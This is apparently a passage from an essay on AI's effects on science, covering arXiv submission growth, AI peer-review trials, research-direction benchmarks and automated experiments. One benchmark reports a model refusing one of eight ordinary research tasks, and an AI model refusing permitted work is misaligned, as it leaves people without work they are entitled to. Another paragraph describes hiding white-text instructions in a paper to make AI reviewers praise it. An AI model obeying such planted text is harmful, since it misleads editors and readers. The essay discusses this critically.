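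Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, looked for changes in arXiv's growth rate. The archive had grown by about 9 per cent a year for decades. Growth sped up after 2022, but only because of computer science, while the number of papers with no computer science listing kept growing at about 8 per cent a year. Then, between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could work alone for long stretches, the number of papers in the other fields rose sharply. It has since been 17 per cent above trend.

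Mathematics grew most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. A mathematician spending one minute on each abstract would have needed 66 hours for the 2025 month and 137 for the 2026 month. About two-thirds of the growth came from more authors rather than from a few people posting constantly.

Fields that depend on experiments changed less. The number of papers in theoretical high-energy physics grew by 21.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 4.3 per cent a year earlier, while growth in the experimental branch slowed from 13.8 to 10.6 per cent. In quantitative biology, the closest of these groups to Harris's own field, output fell by 3.4 per cent, but single-author papers rose by 44 per cent. Perhaps people are using agents for work they once shared with colleagues. Submission counts can't show whether this is so, which papers used AI, or whether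 those papers are any good, so Contaldi has to infer the cause from the timing and the pattern across fields.

Contaldi's paper is itself a fair example of mass-produced science. Claude Opus 5.5 fetched the data, ran the analysis and wrote a first draft in under four hours. Contaldi interacted with it about 60 times during the work, and thinks the job would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

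Conferences have the same problem and less capacity to handle it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the artificial intelligence conference AAAI received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous one. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) notes that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the reviewing without pay. A committee that nearly tripled in a year probably includes many people with little reviewing experience.

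Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, finds signs of AI writing in 25 to 50 per cent of economics working papers by summer 2026. The number of working papers has grown substantially, but submissions to conferences and journals have not grown as much.

### Whether AI users write more papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) carried out the best-known study of individual scientists, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They built a detector by comparing abstracts from before ChatGPT with a language model's rewrites of them, and ran it on 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. They counted an author as an AI user from the first abstract the detector flagged. Compared with similar authors who had no flagged papers, the users' output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on the biology archive bioRxiv and 60 per cent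 on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities.

The gains were as little as 24 per cent for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, and as much as 89 per cent for those with Asian names at Asian institutions. This is roughly what one would expect if AI mostly saved people the work of writing in a second language.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in dating LLM adoption by an author's first flagged paper. The month before that paper contains no flagged papers by definition, so it is likely to have few papers at all, whereas the later months are ordinary. In a simple model where a detector flags 30 per cent of papers at random, output seems to jump by 43 per cent even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Renault and colleagues then replaced the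 AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", and got an average increase just as large.

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the flaw is real but say it doesn't account for the whole result. They found that the output of authors whom the detector flagged in 2023 was 17 or 25 per cent higher in early 2024 than in early 2022, depending on how strict the detector was. A more conservative comparison, which put future AI users in the control group, gave an increase of about 7 per cent. They don't claim that AI caused any of these increases.

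The smaller numbers seem more believable. They also fit better with Contaldi's finding that fields outside computer science grew at their usual pace in those years. But the dispute is about chatbots that help with prose, and the surge of 2026 came after agents arrived that could also do the analysis.

### When good writing stops being a clue

Busy readers have long judged papers partly by their writing, on the theory that careful writers probably also did careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this still works. They scored each abstract's complexity, using sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions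 to the machine-learning conference ICLR showed the same reversal.

So elaborate prose in an AI-assisted paper had become a mild warning sign. But reviewers may have recognised the style and marked papers down for it, in which case the reversal is weaker evidence about the research itself. Either way, readers can no longer take polished prose as evidence of effort.

Scientific prose has meanwhile changed in much the same direction everywhere. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million abstracts and found that in 2024 vocabulary became sharply more complex while sentence structure became simpler. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) describes a similar pattern in four collections of abstracts, with longer words and lower readability scores. Lin and colleagues think the change helps scholars who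 work in a second language but takes papers further from the language of the public, whom Harris expects to benefit.

Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who lose one shortcut will rely on another, the fame of the authors and their universities. Using AI to review papers doesn't solve this problem. Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, varied only the details about the authors and found that AI-written reviews consistently favoured people from highly ranked institutions. An obvious remedy is to hide the authors' names, as some conferences already do.

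### What archives, journals and funders have changed

ArXiv's volunteer moderators do a lighter check than peer review, and in about a year the archive has added four restrictions on what reaches them. The first requires review articles and position papers in computer science to have proof of acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue. The Decoder reports that arXiv considered many of the review articles little more than an "annotated bibliography". Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Before that, a university email address was enough.

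The third barrier is a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they evidently never checked. Examples from arXiv's Thomas Dietterich, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and a leftover comment such as "would you like me to make any changes?" arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that the standard is "incontrovertible evidence", so the ban catches only careless authors. A study reported by The Next Web found that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Despite this steep rise, more than 99 per cent of papers still did not have this fault.

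Since 1 October 2026 nobody may submit more than two papers to the archive in a calendar month, and rejected papers count. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while the archive works out better rules and tools. It probably won't reduce the volume much. Contaldi calculates that at most 23.5 per cent of September's mathematics papers could have been affected, because only those had an author with three or more papers that month. By 23 October the archive had received 31,672 submissions that month, 14 per cent more than in all of October 2025.

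Avasthi (2026), in a post drafted with Claude's help, objects that the limit ties the amount of science on record to the hours volunteers can spare rather than to the amount of science people do. That is a fair description of the policy, but the alternative is to let the papers in and leave the sorting to readers, who have even less time than the moderators.

Journals have mostly asked authors to disclose their use of AI. The *Journal of Econometrics*, for example, requires authors to name any AI tool they used in preparing a manuscript, explain why, and take full responsibility for the content. The UK's Medical Research Council, which funds research, has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). An interview is much harder to hand over to a language model than a written application, though it costs more and may favour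 well-known applicants.

### How much reviewing AI already does

According to the labels used in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21 per cent, were AI-generated. The labels come from a program that classifies text by how it reads, so it can't distinguish a reviewer who skipped the paper from one who read it closely and let a chatbot write up the notes. The second case is much less worrying. Surveys give higher figures because they also count lighter uses. More than half of researchers use AI in peer review, "often against guidance", according to a 2026 *Nature* headline that Biswas and colleagues cite.

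One reason for the guidance is confidentiality, since a reviewer who pastes an unpublished manuscript into a chatbot gives it to a company. The *Main Track Handbook* of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, forbids reviewers to share submissions with any "unsanctioned" language model, though the conference could still permit approved ones. NeurIPS has also set up an experiment in which consenting reviewers use a language model, some with minimal guidance and others with more structured instructions. The senior reviewers who assess the reviews don't know which group each came from.

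Another conference, ICML, used AI at an earlier stage. In January 2026 it let authors run their drafts through a Google tool before the deadline. About 4,500 papers got feedback, typically within half an hour, and only the authors saw it. This may be the least controversial use of AI in the process, since authors can ignore bad advice and no paper is rejected because of it.

### Trials of AI reviewers

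The largest trial took place at AAAI in autumn 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review beside at least two human ones. The system assessed each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test a formula and search the web for earlier work. Then it drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole job took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. OpenAI paid for it as a sponsor of the conference.

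Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 flaws in published papers to measure how many the system caught. They compared the system with a single plain request for a review.

| Where the flaw was | Caught by a single request | Caught by the AAAI system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
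| **All 783 flaws** | **43%** | **64%** |

The system was best at catching flaws in evaluations and correctness, which belong mostly to validation, and worst at catching flaws in significance, which is close to what Harris means by filtration. The stage devoted to significance caught 53 per cent of those flaws, but some of its findings were left out of the final review. The survey of participants matters too, because these rates count the flaws caught but not the false alarms, so a reviewer that complained about everything would score well.

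That survey drew 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, people rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones at identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher at raising points nobody had considered. But they thought the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38, and to contain technical errors, by 0.22. In written comments, people most often complained that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Nearly half of the committee members who answered said the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and about as many said it had found something a human would have struggled to see. Only 14 per cent said it changed their view of the paper.

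Participation was voluntary and everyone knew which review came from the AI, so enthusiasm or irritation may have biased the answers. King and Worthington (2026) ran a stricter comparison with a newer model in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 drafts that experts had reviewed for a Harvard service, which pays them well for detailed comments. GPT-5.5 compared each AI review with its human counterpart, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which review was which. The AI reviews did better on every measure. They contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

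This is the best evidence so far for Harris's view that AI can become more rigorous than human reviewers. The human reviews were unusually good, and King directs the institute that developed the service, so he had no obvious reason to want its reviews to lose. King and Worthington also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, to test for the possibility that an AI judge might prefer AI prose. The more important limit is that the service's reviews are meant to help improve a draft, not to judge whether a journal should publish it, and nobody measured whether the papers got better.

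Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews disagree. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. The results seem to depend heavily on the model and the instructions, as the AAAI table also suggests.

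AI reviewers look weaker against people who try to deceive them (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*). An author could, for instance, hide an instruction to praise the paper in white text, which the model would read but a human wouldn't see. Authors had little to gain from such tricks at AAAI, because the AI review carried no score and replaced no human reviewer. The good results there therefore can't show how well AI reviewers would resist deception if they decided which papers to accept.

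### Checking the data and the code

Harris's prediction depends on agents checking the data and code, which these trials barely tested. The AAAI system could run snippets of code, but it worked from the PDF. King and Worthington's reviewer saw the manuscript with its figures and tables, and in one version could also search the web. The trials show that AI can read a paper at least as critically as a good human reviewer, which is a different skill from finding the line of code that reversed left and right.

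The closest evidence on that skill is less encouraging. Agents without a reference solution missed many of the mistakes in converted brain data, and AI reviewers passed most of the analyses by agents with opposite beliefs. Models have improved since those tests, and human reviewers rarely open the data, so AI could do better than they do without being especially good. It would help most with tedious questions that have definite answers, such as whether the code runs, whether it produces the numbers in the paper, and whether the number of mice in the text matches the number in the files.

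Human judgment is hardest to replace at the last step of validation, deciding whether the finding "these neurons fire more after a flash" justifies the claim "this area processes vision". An agent can check every line of the analysis and still not settle this, because experts disagree about what the words mean.

### What Google DeepMind's researchers propose

*Conjecture Machines*, which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, uses "validation" more broadly than Harris does, to mean testing whether an idea holds up in reality. Its main argument is that agents have made ideas easy to produce, while tests remain slow and expensive. In one example, Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two candidate drugs for liver fibrosis from his own reading, and the company's agent, Co-Scientist, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs worked and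 neither of Peltz's did. Although the agent did better, nobody could have known which of the five drugs would work without the tests.

Google DeepMind therefore wants governments to pay for more laboratory capacity, open existing facilities to researchers who need to test computer-generated ideas, and invest in automated labs. For peer review, it suggests that authors document their use of AI with "Human-AI Interaction Cards", short records of the prompts and outputs behind the key insights. It would also let reviewers use agents that show their reasoning and cite evidence, starting with tasks the agents are likely to do well, such as detecting errors.

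The company makes scientific agents and stands to gain if public money pays for scientists and reviewers to use them, which is a good reason to discount its call for urgent, widespread access. The proposal to begin with error detection is better supported, since the AAAI results also favor it and came from a group of mostly university researchers, though with OpenAI's sponsorship. The cards seem useful for honest authors but would do little about dishonest ones, who could leave out the prompts that gave the wrong answer.

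### A personal review for each reader

Harris also suggests that AI may eventually write a separate review for every reader, based on that reader's preferences and views of what makes research good. A journal reviewer has to guess what thousands of subscribers will find important. An AI writing for someone who studies eye movements in mice could explain that a paper's main result is already known but that its recording method would solve that reader's problem.

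Some early evidence suggests that AI can widen what people read. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million views and downloads to study what happened after Microsoft's Bing search engine added an AI chat in February 2023. People arriving from Bing opened books 26 per cent more often than those arriving from Google, and read slightly newer papers. The study found no sign that they concentrated on famous papers, as some had feared they would. This result is about search rather than peer review, but search is the first step in choosing what to read.

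If readers relied on personal reviews, though, they would lose a common standard. A journal's decision is crude, but everyone can see the same one. Hiring committees, funders and doctors use it to avoid judging every paper afresh, and it gives people who disagree a shared starting point. Private reviews written to suit each reader's views would not provide one. The risk is greater outside science. Someone who distrusts vaccines and asks for reviews that respect their idea of good research may only get better-written reasons to keep distrusting them.

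The opposite danger is that the reviews differ only on the surface. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that AI reviewers lack the diversity of perspective of human reviewers. Suppose three people review a paper and each has a 40 per cent chance of spotting a particular flaw. If their chances are independent, at least one will spot it 78 per cent of the time. A model that catches 64 per cent of flaws is much better than any one of them, but if it misses the same flaws every time, three reviews from it still catch only 64 per cent. People share blind spots too, so the real human figure would be lower. But a blind spot in one widely used model would affect every field at once, and authors who had polished their drafts with the same model would already have removed the flaws it can detect.

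Harris's distinction offers a way to limit both dangers. Whether a paper's code reproduces its figures doesn't depend on who is reading, so journals could publish one open record of such checks, made with several companies' models and some human reviewers. Importance does vary between readers, and a personal agent could use that record when judging it. Harris suggests that people may find new work sorting good research from bad for journal readers, policymakers and the public. Keeping the record accurate would be such work, though today's reviewers are mostly unpaid.

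## Choosing questions, defining concepts and running experiments

Researchers make many of their most important decisions long before a reviewer sees a paper. They choose a question, work out exactly what it means and collect the data. Harris expects people to keep doing all three for a while, though for different reasons.

### Choosing the next experiment

The job Harris calls "direction" in The Transmitter starts with a large choice, such as deciding it is worth knowing how mice weigh evidence. That choice leads to hundreds of smaller ones about what to try next, and the best evidence about AI concerns the smaller ones.

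In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 language models eight research problems in AI, such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The models could only describe experiments in words. A separate coding agent ran each experiment on one graphics chip and wrote a report, which the model read before proposing the next experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, tackled the same problems under the same limits, without using AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

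The main score measures speed. If the best expert on a problem needed 40 hours of chip time to reach some result and a model needed 20, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, equivalent to matching the best expert's final result in about 17 hours instead of 40. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' speed scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, ignoring how long they took, has doubled only about every 15 months.

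None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component with no precedent in the literature. But neither did any of the experts' submissions, so perhaps the tasks don't call for invention. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated a run, which seems more worrying for neuroscience. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied when they ran the same thing twice, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

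Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and a way of scoring the answers, so the models never had to decide whether a problem was worth solving. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Brain research is usually closer to this harder version. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* points out that biology offers few rewards that are both easy to verify and meaningful, and the agents that tracked fruit flies without labelled examples often made their own work worse. Feedback is also slower in brain research, where training a mouse can take weeks, while scoring a TasteVal submission typically takes under ten minutes. Neuroscientists therefore have far fewer chances to learn from a bad guess.

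### Choosing the question

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to testing the bigger choice. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments inspired by each, once working alone and once as a team. Other agents then attempted all 415 proposals. Three models judged the results and rated 194 of the experiments sound and valuable, and searches found no close earlier work on those. But of the experiments that ran, 66 per cent built on the original paper, 24 per cent checked one of its claims and only 5 per cent opened a new direction.

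The agents also tended to have the same ideas. For one paper, which described a faster way of generating text, all eight setups based on the four larger models first proposed the same check of the same argument. If thousands of laboratories ask the same few models what to do next, many may run the same experiment.

Before anyone ran the experiments, each agent ranked its own five ideas. In 38 per cent of cases, its first choice was the idea the judges later valued most, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. Choosing the idea the agent had written down first worked about as well. Kanke had no human judges or competitors, so the study can't show that researchers would choose better, and many human papers are obvious follow-ups too.

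The companies that build the best agents did not seem to trust them to decide what to study or how to spend the money, at least in early 2026. Kanke cites an assessment of four leading companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no sign that agents were making these decisions. Companies do use AI to choose within limits that people have set. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Science AI workbench*, the company Manifold had AI nominate the biological targets for its latest experiments by ranking candidates against criteria that Manifold had learned from its own data.

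Harris says people will steer research until AI is better at "knowing what scientific questions humans want answered". Part of this is knowledge, and a model that had read millions of patients' questions might know better than a panel of professors what patients care about. But people want different things. If a funder can afford either a treatment for 300 children with a rare disease or a better map of the visual cortex, it would help to know how much everyone wants each, but someone still has to decide whose wishes count for more. According to R&D World, Anthropic plans to run its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases that traditional drug companies wouldn't pursue. More knowledge of biology couldn't settle that choice, because it depends on whom the company wants to help.

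AI could therefore reach Harris's end point and still leave people with the most contested part of the job. They could hand that over too, but that would mean giving up authority over public money, and they might reasonably refuse even if AI would make better decisions.

### What it means for a neuron to encode something

Scientists often have to make a question more precise before they can answer it. Harris calls this "conceptual refinement", or explication, and expects people to take part in it until AI surpasses them at this kind of reasoning.

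The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out his account of explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). An explication replaces an inexact everyday concept with an exact one. In one of Carnap's examples, people once counted whales as fish because whales live in water. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, and it proved more useful because the animals it covers have much more in common. Carnap required a new concept to be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, to have exact rules, to be fruitful in leading to general laws, and to be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

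Harris mentions "encoding" as one of the neuroscience concepts with several definitions. Suppose a neuron always fires 5 spikes when a mouse sees picture A, but fires either 0 or 10 spikes, with equal chance, when the mouse sees picture B. Whether the neuron encodes the picture depends on the definition of "encodes".

| Meaning of "encodes the picture" | Does this neuron do it? |
|---|---|
| Its average spike count differs between A and B | No, the average is 5 for both |
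| Its spike count carries information about the picture | Yes, the count always identifies the picture |
| A second cell that fires when the count passes one threshold could tell A from B | Partly, it would be right 75 per cent of the time |
| Changing the neuron's activity would change what the mouse does | A recording alone can't answer this |

The second row has a precise measure called mutual information. If A and B are equally likely, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. A count of 5 means A, and a count of 0 or 10 means B, so no uncertainty remains after the observer sees the count. The neuron therefore carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most it could. For the third row, suppose the second cell signals "B" whenever it receives more than 7 spikes. It gets every A right but only half of the Bs, so it is correct 75 per cent of the time.

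Harris's example of a factual question for an agent was whether neurons in some brain area respond to visual stimuli. An agent that compares averages would leave out a neuron that an agent measuring information would rank among the best in the area. Neither agent would be mistaken, because they define "respond" differently. The information-based definition is probably right for an engineer building a device to read out brain activity. A scientist who wants to know what the mouse sees needs to know whether the rest of the brain can use the signal.

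An agent can easily list such definitions and calculate most of the answers. Choosing between the definitions is harder, and no program can check the choice as Lean checks a proof. Carnap pointed out that an explication can't strictly be right or wrong, only satisfactory or unsatisfactory, because the vague idea it replaces has no exact meaning to compare it with. So the reinforcement learning that Harris expects to keep improving AI at mathematics has no obvious score to use here.

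### An equation for $8.25

Harris thinks current models can help refine concepts but are "not yet on par with humans". He cites no test, though his own research on tuning curves provides some evidence. A tuning curve describes how a neuron's response weakens as a stimulus becomes less like the one it responds to most strongly, such as a striped pattern at a particular angle.

Measurements show that the activity of neuron populations in the visual cortex varies in a great many independent ways. But according to *AI-discovered tuning equations explain high-dimensional population codes*, all the usual smooth tuning curves predict that a few kinds of variation account for nearly all of it. *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery* describes using AI to look for a simple equation that would fit the measurements.

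Harris wrote in posts in November 2025 that the AI found one in 45 minutes, using $8.25 worth of a language model's output. The usual bell curve squares the distance from the preferred stimulus, and the new equation raises it to a power p that can differ between neurons. In simplified form:

response = exp(−(distance ÷ width)^p)

When p is 2, the curve has a rounded top, and a stimulus that is off by a tenth of the width lowers the neuron's response by only 1 per cent. When p is 1, the curve has a sharp point, and the same small change lowers the response by nearly 10 per cent. Most cells had a p of about 1. Harris's team had asked the AI only to describe single cells, but they then proved that these sharp peaks produce the rich population activity that had been puzzling.

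Harris says that people could have thought of the equation but didn't. This resembles the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, where a patient search found something that experts could have found if they had looked there. The example also shows how AI and people currently divide the work. The AI had the clear target of fitting the data with a simple formula. People noticed the conflict, decided that it mattered and proved why the new formula resolved it.

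Other attempts to discover equations with language models are harder to assess. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that standard tests often use famous equations, which were probably in the models' training data. A model that produces one may therefore be recalling it rather than discovering it.

### Collins on inventing new language

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, made a similar complaint about much older software. In the 1980s people credited a program called BACON with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but it was given data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler first had to work out what counted as data. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins argues that scientists do this as members of a community that can find new words for problems nobody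 foresaw. In his view, a language belongs to the group that speaks it, and language models aren't members of such groups even though they have absorbed an enormous amount of their writing.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example from the early days of a type of gas laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy it by mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential. People could pass the trick on without knowing why it worked, and nobody wrote down the reason until later.

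Collins does allow AI a large role in what he calls "hypernormal" science, where researchers agree on the basic entities and methods and mostly need time and resources to solve the remaining puzzles. His main example is molecular biology, which fits a 2026 announcement by Anthropic. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that on 23 September the company said a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first "discovery" in that field. The article also reports an objection close to Collins's own, that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools, so presenting the AI as the discoverer is misleading.

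The best reply to Collins starts from his and Thorne's concession that a language model could conceivably join an expert group and learn from its conversations, although they think it would first need something like a general apprenticeship in the subject. They also think it would be dangerous to train models on large amounts of uncontrolled speech. If they are right, the obstacle is access to experts' conversations, and a laboratory could provide some by letting an agent follow its meetings. The laser example suggests another solution. Newcomers relied on their colleagues partly because testing dozens of layouts would have taken too long. A machine that could physically build and test every layout might discover the short wire without anyone's help.

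Collins and Thorne are less convincing when they attribute the models' apparent progress to people writing down more of the answers. Nobody had written down a disproof of Erdős's conjecture until OpenAI's model produced one. Collins can answer that mathematics is a closed space with fixed rules, like chess. But a lot of science becomes closed in the same way once someone has defined the terms. Whether a neuron encodes a picture is an open question until someone defines "encode", for example as the spike count carrying information about the picture. On this reading, Collins and Harris largely agree about which part of science needs people now, and disagree mainly about whether it always will.

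The AI researcher Tom Zahavy is somewhere between them. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports his suggestion that agents could invent new axioms if they could act inside a physically consistent simulation, for example by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift, and see what happens. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that AI may express its findings in concepts that don't map onto human ones. That would prove Collins wrong about machines and new language, but scientists might not understand the findings.

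### Understanding a model that someone else built

Theoretical neuroscientists already face a mild version of this problem. A theorist has an idea about how a brain circuit works, turns it into equations and then code, and compares the results with data. The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought*, an essay by DePasquale with comments from seven other neuroscientists, describes how coding agents have cut this work from months to days or even hours. An experimenter can now ask for a fairly advanced statistical model of their data and have it, with an explanation, within an afternoon. This speed should help theorists do what they are supposed to be good at, trying many ideas and rejecting most of them before anyone runs an expensive experiment.

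But building a model slowly, piece by piece, shows theorists the gaps in their own reasoning, because they can't turn a vague idea into an equation. DePasquale worries that students who skip this stage will never understand their own models, and that the field could become "prolific but shallow". One of the commenters thinks the danger extends well beyond students, because language models regularly write code that seems to test an idea but contains errors or hidden assumptions that don't show in the output. The same commenter sees a possible benefit in that researchers may have to think harder about why they want a model if anyone can produce one to support any idea.

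AI can also search through millions of possible models by itself. DePasquale compares this to the arrival of the spectroscope, an instrument that splits light into its colours. In the 1860s it led scientists to propose many new chemical elements. Helium was real, but "coronium" was not, and physicists took decades to explain the light that had suggested it. Similarly, a model that fits the data very well could describe something real, as helium did, or something that doesn't exist.

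People can still come to understand a model they did not build, much as they understand a colleague's. They can remove one part at a time to see what changes, work out what the model must predict in a new situation, and test that prediction. This is far easier when the model is small. Harris's team could prove a theorem about its new equation because the equation was simple and differed from the familiar one in a single parameter. One commenter proposes the sensible standard that the process should end in something a person can understand and verify, whether it came from traditional work, AI or some other source.

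Agents can help with some of the routine checking. The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists vibe code?* describes a system that was about as good as a competent first-year graduate student at reproducing well-known findings, such as that visual neurons respond most strongly to lines at particular angles. It is still uncertain whether the system can find anything new.

### Science for the sake of understanding

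Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer, who study complex systems, think people will still have plenty to do because science is often a pursuit of understanding, while technology is largely about performing a task as well as possible. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), they imagine aliens who arrive on Earth already knowing everything scientists hope to discover. People would have to learn to communicate with the aliens, then spend perhaps generations learning what they know and debating what it means.

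They support this with examples of activities that continued after better machines appeared. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet more people play chess now than ever, and top players use the programs as coaches. Cars are far faster than marathon runners, but nobody concludes that running is pointless. Mechanical watchmakers nearly went out of business after the more accurate quartz watch appeared in 1969, then recovered by making increasingly ingenious mechanical watches.

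These are good reasons for people to keep doing science, but weaker reasons for anyone to pay them. Chess.com has more than 150 million members, but very few of them can earn a living from the game. Patients and taxpayers support brain research largely because they hope for treatments, and Kempes and Krakauer accept that usefulness is a good reason to invest in science. If machines supplied the treatments, the remaining case for funding human neuroscientists would look more like the case for funding classical music, which governments support on a smaller scale than medical research.

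Krenn and Champion (2026) raise a different challenge in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*. They want to turn aims such as understanding, curiosity and surprise into a form that artificial scientists could pursue. If that works, people will no longer be the only ones who seek understanding. Kempes and Krakauer have a fair answer, since a machine could understand the brain without any person understanding it. People who want to understand it would still have to learn, probably from the machine.

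### How a closed loop works

Harris's third role for people is the physical work of experiments. Computers have already taken over some of it through closed-loop experiments, in which a computer uses each result to choose the next test. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example from the University of Liverpool, a search for a mixture that produces hydrogen from water under light.

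1. The chemists choose the goal, the measurement and the ingredients that the robot may combine.
2. A program picks a batch of mixtures. Some resemble the best ones so far, and others explore combinations that nobody has tried.
3. The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, moves around an ordinary laboratory, preparing the vials and taking them to the instruments that shine light on them and measure the hydrogen.
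4. The program uses the results to update its estimate of how each ingredient affects the output.
5. It picks the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

In eight days the robot ran 688 experiments and found mixtures six times as active as those it started with.

Language models have since begun to take over the second step. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40 per cent. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), which used a robotic research platform at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, suggests how to use a language model efficiently in such a system. The model planned where a conventional program should search for an equation,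 which took about a fifth as much text processing as having the model write the equations itself. The average results were also slightly better, although the test used 74 physics equations that were already known.

In neuroscience, a computer can design the images an animal sees. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”* describes a study by Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce with macaque monkeys. An image generator makes a set of pictures, the monkey looks at them while electrodes record its neurons, and a program uses the responses to steer the generator towards pictures that make the neurons fire more. Wang and Ponce ran two generators in parallel, and found that one specialising in textures suited neurons at early stages of the visual system, while one that makes objects was a better match for neurons at later stages.

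The method avoids the mistake of choosing only pictures that make sense to people. A researcher who does that may never find the odd pattern that a neuron responds to most. In the Harvard Gazette's version of the article, Wang warns that it is tempting to see a neuron respond to a cat and call it a "cat neuron".

But a closed loop can improve only what it measures. If a program searches for the pictures with the highest average response, it will rank A and B equally for the neuron that fires 5 spikes to one and 0 or 10 to the other, and miss that the neuron's responses distinguish them perfectly. Someone has to choose the goal and the definition before the loop starts, so automating the experiment does not remove the need for Harris's first two roles.

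### Robots and live animals

Harris expects experiments on animal behaviour to need people for many years, until robots are better at the physical work. Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, is more optimistic. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* (Albergotti, 2026), he predicts that humanoid robots with dexterous hands will handle mice and slice tissue "in the coming years", so that laboratories can run around the clock. He wrote this after a week of meetings with leading figures in biotechnology, many of whom presumably hope it is true, and he describes no robot that can do it yet. The two forecasts may not conflict, since "the coming years" could mean many years.

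Much of an animal experiment is already automated. In the International Brain Laboratory's task, a computer shows the pattern, records which way the mouse turns the wheel and delivers the reward. People still do most of the work before and after the task. They look after the mouse, get it used to being handled, operate on its skull, lower a fragile probe into its brain and later examine the tissue to see where the probe went.

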